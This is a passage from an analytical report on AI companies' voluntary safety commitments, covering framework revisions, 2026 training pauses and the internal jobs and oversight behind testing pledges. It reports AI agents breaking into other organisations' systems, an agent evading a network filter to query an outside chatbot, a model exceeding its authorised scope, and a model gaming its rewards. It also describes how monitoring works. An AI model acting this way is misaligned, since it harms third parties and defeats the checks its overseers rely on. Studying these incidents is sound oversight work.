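| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls, and "aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

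These dates bring the 2026 accord closer to the advice that Wang and colleagues drew from the 2023 pledges. They recommended that a commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Hiring an auditor by 31 December is a specific goal, whereas nobody could say when a company had done enough to "advance privacy". But the reported terms do not set the internal team's size or powers, or how much the auditor must be allowed to see, and the board committee's deadline is only an aim. The order of the dates is also odd, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards that those auditors would presumably check.

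The second recommendation was to fit commitments to each company's role in the industry. The accord partly does this, because it applies to companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, and its six signatories are less varied than the sixteen of 2023. But it still applies the same four layers to Nvidia, which mainly supplies chips to the others, as to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The accord does least on the third recommendation, public verification. Wang and colleagues suggested, for example, that six months after signing, each company publish a report on what it had done about each commitment. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four layers requires the company to publish them, so outsiders may learn that it has hired an auditor but never learn what the auditor found. The process for internal controls is the only item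 in the December timetable that companies must announce.

After reviewing the election accord, the Brennan Center had proposed that companies pay into a common fund for audits and that a board of independent experts supervise the auditors. This would create a small central body with money and staff that no single company controlled. Under the 2026 accord, by contrast, each company chooses and hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial reason not to upset the company.

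The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company largely decides what those controls are meant to do. Auditors of the chemical industry's code had a similar task, and researchers found no clear effect on pollution. The minimum standards due in January could make the AI audits more demanding if they specify what a model must not be able to do or when a company has to stop training it. If they only require each company to have a monitoring process, an auditor could approve a weak process as long as the company follows it.

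A company that already had a safety team, an outside evaluator and a suitable board committee in September could also meet most of the deadlines without changing anything. To find out whether the accord made a difference, a researcher would need to know what each of the six companies had in place just before signing.

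## Have AI companies kept their own safety policies when keeping them was costly?

AI companies promised at Seoul to hold back dangerous models, but each company's own safety framework determines what that promise requires, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised theirs. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI halted some of their training for weeks at a time, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release, so there are now some cases of costly restraint to examine.

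### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if models improve faster than safeguards.

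The main revisions up to February 2026 appear in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and in the company's online version history.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic will pause training if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | The promise stays, but one automatic trigger becomes a prompt for more tests, and a three-month testing interval becomes six |
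| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A new threshold for weapons development, and two thresholds for AI research in place of one |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop as many kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | The unconditional promise to pause goes |

The promise itself stayed in place until 2026, but Anthropic eased some of the conditions around it. In 2024 it removed the trigger for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. The first version of the policy automatically required stricter safeguards for such models, but Anthropic later concluded that these abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3.

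In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the part of its ASL-3 security standard that covers employees who might steal a model. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, according to the company's version history, and the new text excluded more insiders. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month.

Anthropic also seems to have missed a deadline for writing its ASL-4 measures. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, which dates from the policy's first version, includes a commitment to write them before reaching ASL-3. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic (2026) still described its higher levels as "largely undefined", although by then it had changed what the levels referred to.

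None of this proves bad faith, since a company that discovers it put a threshold in the wrong place should move it. But outsiders can't tell from the edit alone whether the company learned something or found the safeguard too burdensome.

Version 3.0 was a bigger change. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting models against well-resourced state hackers, for example, is now mostly a recommendation to the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It did give up its promise to stop if the next set of safeguards was not ready.

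Anthropic replaced it with a narrower promise to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and that its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

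These conditions do not cover a close race against a careless rival. Suppose Anthropic and a competitor with poor safeguards are two months apart. Anthropic has no significant lead and the competitor has not contained the risk, so the conditions do not require Anthropic to delay, however dangerous its own model is.

The condition about competitors also depends on information that nobody is responsible for collecting. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often have to use its best judgement about what its rivals are doing. It adds that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each leading developer's safety case is good enough, which would amount to having a central body.

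### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

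The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

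Finally, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND has described its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That is fair, because a safety level that any company could pass would have been symbolic adoption.

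Roger Dearnaley illustrates the argument about competition with numbers in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose a company believes that AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if it moves fast itself, and 60 per cent if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then, by its own estimate, raise the risk of disaster from 20 to 40 per cent. The weak point is the company's confidence in itself. If the leaders of three companies each believe this about their own firm, all three will keep going even though at least two must be wrong.

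Critics saw the old pledge as the core of Anthropic's claim to be different. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West describes it as a promise to stop building tools that the company could not control. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, accepts that one company's pause may not make the world safer, but criticizes the industry's most safety-focused company for removing its own founding promise when nobody had forced it to.

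Some people dispute that Anthropic ever promised to pause alone. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, participants argue over an earlier essay about if-then commitments, which mentioned delaying development "if needed" without specifying what would happen if rivals carried on. Anthropic is clearer in the new policy's introduction, where it describes the previous version as a commitment to reduce risk to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same.

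Anthropic also writes there that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals do not, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise before it had to keep or break it. This shows that the written promise did not last, but not whether Anthropic would have paused while rivals continued.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied their promises to their rivals

OpenAI had already given itself a similar way out. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it could deploy a model only if the model's risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if the score was "high" or lower. In April 2025, it replaced these limits with a requirement for sufficient safeguards. Models at the High capability level needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, and models at the Critical level needed them during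 development too.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

Those conditions limit how far OpenAI can go, but they compare it with the least careful company. If a rival's filters stopped 20 per cent of dangerous requests, OpenAI's would count as stronger if they stopped 21 per cent. The condition about overall risk may not help much, since OpenAI could argue that anyone who wanted to cause harm would use the rival's model anyway.

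The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included a broader condition, that Google's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted them. It presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they would protect society only if all the relevant companies used them.

By February 2026, all three companies had made at least some of their strictest safeguards depend on what the others did. This has some merit, because in the earlier two-company game a promise lasted only if a company that broke it could expect its rival to respond. But none of the three frameworks gives anyone the job of checking the other companies or getting them all to begin.

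*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, 7 July 2026) reported that a third-party review had found leading AI companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. Whether a company has weakened its policy can depend on how a reviewer counts. Anthropic's February revision, for example, would count as one deleted commitment, or as none if the reviewer looked only at safeguards already in use. Anthropic also announced that revision publicly, in a long post. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

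### What the companies held back in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and models made by Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into companies or other organisations during cybersecurity tests. Most of the cases of restraint in the table followed one of these incidents or a similar one.

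| Made public | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Some training for several weeks | Break-ins at three organisations |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent that got round network limits |
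| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Early training of its next model for at least six weeks | No incident, according to its chief executive |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's conduct in August is the closest match between a written rule and a costly decision. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified the safeguards and security the model needed. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and the delay to OpenAI's largest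 planned run.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, and it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The framework allowed OpenAI to proceed once its safeguards were sufficient, but OpenAI wrote that standard and decided that it had met it. The release began only 27 days after OpenAI's first warning. That may have been long enough, but the public largely had to rely on OpenAI's own judgment.

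OpenAI may have paused in August for reasons other than its framework, since it had just discovered that its agents had attacked another company. Almost any business would want to know how that happened before continuing, if only to avoid being sued over another attack. Axios reported the same month that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the attack, so the company was applying a policy it already intended to change.

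The September pause fits the framework less well, because OpenAI's thresholds mainly concern what a model can do, and the problem in September was something an agent had done. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a network filter on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, a condition it would again judge for itself.

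Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more than the training pauses did. The company had already paid to develop the model and gave up any revenue from the October release, although customers could presumably still use GPT-6 Astra. KTVU attributed the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

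But such a model would also have been hard to sell, because customers who ask an agent to check their own networks do not want it to break into a supplier's. Shelving it therefore served OpenAI's interest, as preventing accidents did for chemical companies. The decision is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would withhold a model that did what customers wanted but endangered everyone else.

#### Anthropic's summer pause

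Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs in July and found that its model Claude had broken into three organisations. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a narrower pause in the riskier environments it uses for reinforcement learning, and a halt to outside cyber evaluations.

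Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that product teams also stopped developing new features during the pause, while about 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning. The pause would therefore end when the work was finished instead of on a set date, though Anthropic decided what counted as finished.

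The policy did not require any of this, at least in its February wording, which made delays depend on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors and had no rule for pausing after an incident. The incident is the obvious explanation, but incidents do not always lead to pauses. Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models on 5 August, yet by early September OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading companies to have announced that they had paused training. Google's model had broken into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

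#### The delay announced on 30 November

No incident seems to have caused Anthropic's next delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive announced that it had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic had recently decided to require better security and alignment (making a model behave according to human values and intentions) for its next generation of models than it then had. The passage quoted by StanislavKrym reads, "we undertook it proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

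Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models but had continued to update its existing ones in recent months.

The delay probably went beyond what the February policy required. That policy required Anthropic to wait only if it had a significant lead with a highly capable model, or if all its competitors with such models had stronger safeguards. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which does not sound like a significant lead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic was therefore holding back without a clear promise to do so, nine months after it dropped a promise that might have required the delay.

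It is hard to say how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But METR estimated in the autumn that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, Anthropic would make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress even if it stopped completely for six weeks. It could also keep working on existing models during the delay. OpenAI had lost time too, so Anthropic may not have fallen far behind its main rival.

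Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the delay. This does not prove that the delay cost the company nothing, because something else may have moved the price. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated. Even so, the rise weakens the claim that shareholders will always make a company race.

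A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to use its computing power for later stages of training. Another reader replied that employees would expose a trick like that. Outsiders cannot settle this from the post because they would need to see the schedule Anthropic had before it decided to pause.

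If the delay was real, Anthropic had several reasons for it besides concern for the public. Better security protects its most valuable property from theft, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Former supporters were also criticising the company. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

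Regulation may also have mattered. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that control of Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing. Grande (2026) notes that on the same day the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI asked for tighter rules and pointed to their own voluntary pauses. The two companies were using restraint to support a request for rules that would also slow their rivals, whereas the usual theory of regulatory threat is that companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation.

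A company may do much less alone than it would accept under a common rule. Amodei, for example, wants the law to make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version on its own.

### Rigid and flexible promises

The argument that companies weaken their safety promises as soon as those promises constrain them relies largely on timing. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it activated ASL-3. It dropped the pledge to pause when, by its own account, some of its models were approaching the thresholds and might already have crossed them. The Next Web adds that in 2026 the company withheld its most powerful model from the public and later released it, though releasing a model doesn't break a promise if the company has dealt with the danger in the meantime.

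Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised, including filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and kept them in version 3.0 of its policy. It described the burden as reasonable. Because Anthropic kept the promises it found manageable but changed the one that might have stopped it, the title of the Tech Trenches article is roughly accurate.

The rival argument is that a company with a rigid pledge would eventually have broken it or stopped publishing a policy, whereas a flexible policy kept companies paying attention to safety. The best evidence for this is that Anthropic paused twice in the ten months after it dropped the pledge, and that OpenAI held back repeatedly after it added its clause about competitors. But the revised policies cannot explain much of this restraint, because they did not require most of these pauses. The main exception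 is OpenAI's handling of Astra at the Critical level, where the company seems to have followed a fairly rigid rule to halt until it had specified the safeguards.

Nobody can know what Anthropic would have done in 2026 if it had kept the old pledge. It might have paused for longer, or it might have decided its models were still just below the threshold. Its complaint about ambiguous tests suggests that even a rigid promise leaves plenty of room for judgement when the measurements are poor.

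It also matters what a company is flexible about. Anthropic gave itself more freedom in 2024 over how to test a model, which makes sense when tests go out of date within months, and in 2026 over whether to stop. A company can let its scientists choose the tests and still keep a fixed rule about what happens if they cannot show that a model is safe.

The board member's image of the mast comes from the story of Ulysses, whose sailors tied him to it so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. This worked because he could not untie himself when he heard them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the trust that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it could announce a weaker rule and rely on it the same day. A waiting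 period of a few months would let the company correct mistakes but make it harder to change a rule in order to launch a particular model.

The pauses of 2026 were also short. Those with known lengths lasted from two weeks to several weeks, and Anthropic's November delay had a planned restart. The 2023 pledge would have been harder to keep, because it required waiting as long as the safeguards took, even if a competitor moved ahead. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would realise this, or why people should expect him to stop if he did.

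Anthropic faces a small version of that test in January 2027. The company "will extend the delay if we are not satisfied with our safety and ...", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. If training starts on time, the work may have gone well or the company may have lowered its expectations. Outsiders could tell which only if Anthropic published, before training started, its original goals and what it had finished.

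## What staff, money and authority does a company need to keep its promise?

A company can make a safety promise in good faith and still break it because no one there has the job of keeping it. AI safety frameworks generally include a pledge to test every frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) for dangerous capabilities before release. Keeping that pledge involves at least seven jobs.

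### The jobs behind one pledge

| Job | Who does it | What they need | What happens if the post is empty or the launch date is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the test | Specialists in the danger, such as biologists or security researchers | Time to write new problems for each generation of models | The company reuses a test that the model may have seen in training |
| Run the test | Evaluators and outside testers | Computing power and early access to the model | Testers get whatever time is left before launch |
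| Secure the model | Security engineers | Isolated computers and live monitoring | The model may escape during the test, or a thief may copy it |
| Judge the result | Experts whose own work does not depend on the launch | A threshold that the company set beforehand | Doubtful results count as passes |
| Stop the launch | An executive, safety officer or board | Authority to refuse, and the results in time to use it | Safety staff can only advise |
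| Record the decision | The people who made it | A habit of writing down reasons and objections | Nobody can later work out why the model went ahead |
| Check that all this happened | Auditors from outside the team | Access to records and staff | Nobody notices a skipped step |

If a company does each of the seven jobs properly for nine models in ten, and a failure in one job doesn't affect the others, it will do all seven properly for only 48 per cent of its models. In practice, a fixed launch date can make several jobs fail together. If training finishes three weeks late and the launch date doesn't change, four weeks of testing become one, and the people who judge and record the results have to rush too.

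Writing tests is a permanent job because models improve until the old tests are too easy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently.

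Evaluators can complete every planned test and still miss a danger that none of the tests covers. After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers, the company acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

Running the tests takes people and time. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes OpenAI as having worked with more than 100 outside testers before it launched GPT-4o in 2024. The testers had access to various versions of the model for several months. According to the Washington Post, OpenAI rushed through its internal safety tests of the same model in a week. Both accounts could be true if the outside testers spent most of those months on earlier versions. A company can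 therefore truthfully report months of testing even if the version it releases gets much less.

Security matters during a test as well as after it, because evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. An outside evaluator's environment had internet access by mistake, and Claude used it. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

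Interpreting a test result can take longer than getting it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI took more than three weeks after its first warning about Astra to conclude that the model met this standard, and relied partly on specialists who had tested it against a hardened browser and operating system.

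A company can fill this post and still give its reviewers too much to do. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to rule on each flag, and some reviewers dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. In an invented example, monitors raise 120 flags a day and reviewers can properly examine 100. After 30 days, 600 flags are waiting, and the quickest way to clear them is to call them false alarms.

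Companies usually publish their test results in a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. In Astra's card, OpenAI reported the unwelcome finding that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. An auditor would also want to know who approved the release and whether anyone objected, but a system card doesn't have to include that.

The last job is to check the others, and it needs someone outside the team. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded evaluators.

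### Posts that exist mainly on paper

The American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of symbolic adoption in their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations create many departments and procedures because outsiders expect them. A company with a safety department looks responsible, so investors, customers and officials trust it more, whether or not the department changes anything.

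The rules that outsiders want can get in the way of daily work. An organisation can avoid this conflict by keeping the rules separate from the work, so that it has the department outsiders want but works as before. It then has a reason to avoid close inspection, which would show that the work hasn't changed. It also tends to count activities instead of results, as when a hospital counts the patients it treats rather than the patients it cures. An AI company could similarly report how many tests it ran.

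Executives may sincerely assume that the safety team is controlling the danger, while the safety team assumes that executives would act on a serious warning. Meyer and Rowan thought this kind of mutual confidence allowed such organisations to keep working.

An overloaded department can look like a symbolic one from outside, since both let problems through. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the department's findings have ever led the company to give up anything of value. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. The loss was small and the only account of it is Anthropic's, but a purely symbolic monitoring team would not have caused it.

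### When internal planning changed what factories did

Research on pollution suggests that internal planning can have an effect. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied laws on toxic chemicals that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. These laws required each plant to review its production and write its own goals and procedures for reducing risk, but didn't specify how much to cut or what equipment to use.

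Bennear used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those under such laws with the rest. Plants that had to plan made larger cuts in their toxic releases, measured in total pounds. They were also more likely to change their production to create less waste.

Bennear's result is better than what economists found for Responsible Care, although chemical companies under that code also set their own goals. The obvious difference is that the states made planning compulsory, so reluctant companies could not stay out and careless ones could not join just for their image. AI safety frameworks resemble the state laws in what a company has to write down, but most companies adopted theirs voluntarily, so Bennear's result is at best indirect support for them.

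States that passed these laws may also have put more pressure on polluters in other ways at the same time, which could explain the fall. The totals are in pounds and, unlike King and Lenox's figures, aren't weighted by toxicity, so the danger could have fallen by more or less than the weight. Factories also save money when they waste less raw material, whereas an AI company usually loses money when it finds a reason to delay a model.

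Compulsion may not be essential either. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a Brandeis University working paper, examines state pollution-prevention programmes that it classes as voluntary. It estimates that they reduced the average plant's annual releases by 11 to 15 per cent, and that each $100,000 of federal matching funds a state received for this work reduced releases at its average plant by about a further 1 to 1.5 per cent. Unlike a company's own pledge, though, these programmes had public funding.

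### The 20 per cent that OpenAI promised in 2023

In 2023 OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to superalignment over four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the project, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Sutskever had left, and Leike resigned shortly afterwards and publicly criticised the company's approach to safety, writing that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI distributed the work among other teams, so some of the research may have continued, but the group that could have demanded the promised share of computing power no longer existed.

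The promise was also smaller than it sounded because it was based on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 a few years later, the promised 20 units would fall from 20 per cent of the total to 2 per cent.

Even a generous promise depends on the people who allocate computing power. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers must apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers outside the main work on language models often got too little or nothing. They were not talking about safety teams in particular. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the claim that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research.

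Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that he left decisions on research computing to "Mark" or "Jakob", according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). He presumably meant Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. A safety team would then need to request computing power from the same people who have to make the company's models more capable.

OpenAI has continued to reorganise its safety work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere in early 2026. In July OpenAI merged safety with research as Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems team, announced his departure.

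The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI (2025) had described it as the team that identified, forecast and measured dangerous capabilities. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

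Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* sets out the case for having safety researchers work beside the people building a model, where they can spot problems early, and the case for a separate team, which can act as a counterweight to people who want to move faster. The better choice may depend on the job. Working closely with developers should help someone write and run a test, but it could make it harder for them to judge the result impartially, because their colleagues are waiting to launch.

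### Staff and computing power in 2026

The companies' own figures for 2026 show large temporary efforts but not how much they normally spend on safety.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its models. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine its reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running a monitored model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

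This 20 per cent is a share of the computing power used by the monitored work, so it is not comparable with the superalignment pledge. If the monitored work accounted for 30 per cent of the company's computing power, monitoring would add only 6 per cent to the total. OpenAI does not give the actual proportion in its post. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but the quote includes no figure.

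In August, a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security, according to one unnamed person cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security.

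Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers, described earlier, also included some researchers from model training. By the company's account, the transfer grew out of a security drive that began in early April, before it disclosed its models' break-ins on 30 July. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Anthropic does not give its total number of engineers in the post, so readers cannot tell what share was transferred.

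Anthropic acknowledges that its security effort also overlooked evaluations, where the break-ins happened, and especially evaluations run by third parties. Adding 150 engineers did not help secure them because nobody had made that part of the work.

A company that promises to test every frontier model needs staff for that work for as long as it releases models. Neither company's August post gives the number of permanent safety staff or the share of its total computing power used for safety. Those two figures, reported every year and calculated the same way, would be more informative than a count of engineers moved in an emergency.

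### Who can stop a release?

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. An executive who wants to launch a model can therefore overrule the company's safety experts.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends removing executives' power to overrule the experts. A company might keep that power on the grounds that experts can be wrong and someone has to take responsibility for the final decision. The board committee would then be the main internal check, and it could stop a release only if it learned of the disagreement in time.

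Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticised OpenAI's recent restructuring, says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a model's release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that oversees the company, so it should be more independent than an executive, but it depends on the company's staff for most of its information.

OpenAI published a newer account of its process, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November 2026. A model now needs a safety review before it moves to each new stage. Decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the foundation board's safety committee oversees them. The required review constrains the company, but "may" seems to allow a decision to be made without consulting the advisory group.

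A company's approval rule determines whether a launch goes ahead when nobody makes a decision. Suppose a committee receives the test results the night before a launch and has no time to read them. The company waits if the committee has to sign first, but releases the model if the rule is that the launch goes ahead unless the committee objects.

OpenAI uses a cautious rule for some of its internal work. A highest-priority alert from its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff can stop a suspicious training run without first proving that it is dangerous. The rule doesn't cover the decision to release a finished model.

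The release of Astra is hard to trace through this structure. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that "we" believe the safeguards are sufficient, but it does not disclose who decided, what the advisory group recommended, or whether the leadership agreed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safety experts or the executives held the model back in August.

Anthropic has an officer responsible for its safety policy and a Long-Term Benefit Trust that oversees its mission. Both have a part in changing the policy, which is a different power from stopping a particular model.

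Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders, voting with employees, can overrule the trust. The trust would gain control once enough founders had left. Until then, it could not by itself make Anthropic hold back a model if the founders and employees wanted to proceed. The founders might also use their power to resist investors who wanted a faster launch, so safety depends heavily on what a small group of people believes under this structure.

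Under the White House accord of 2026, each of the six signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, would add a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's description of the committee's duties does not mention a power to stop a release. Without that power, a committee could find a serious problem with a model and the company could still launch it.

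## Can employees hold their company to its word?

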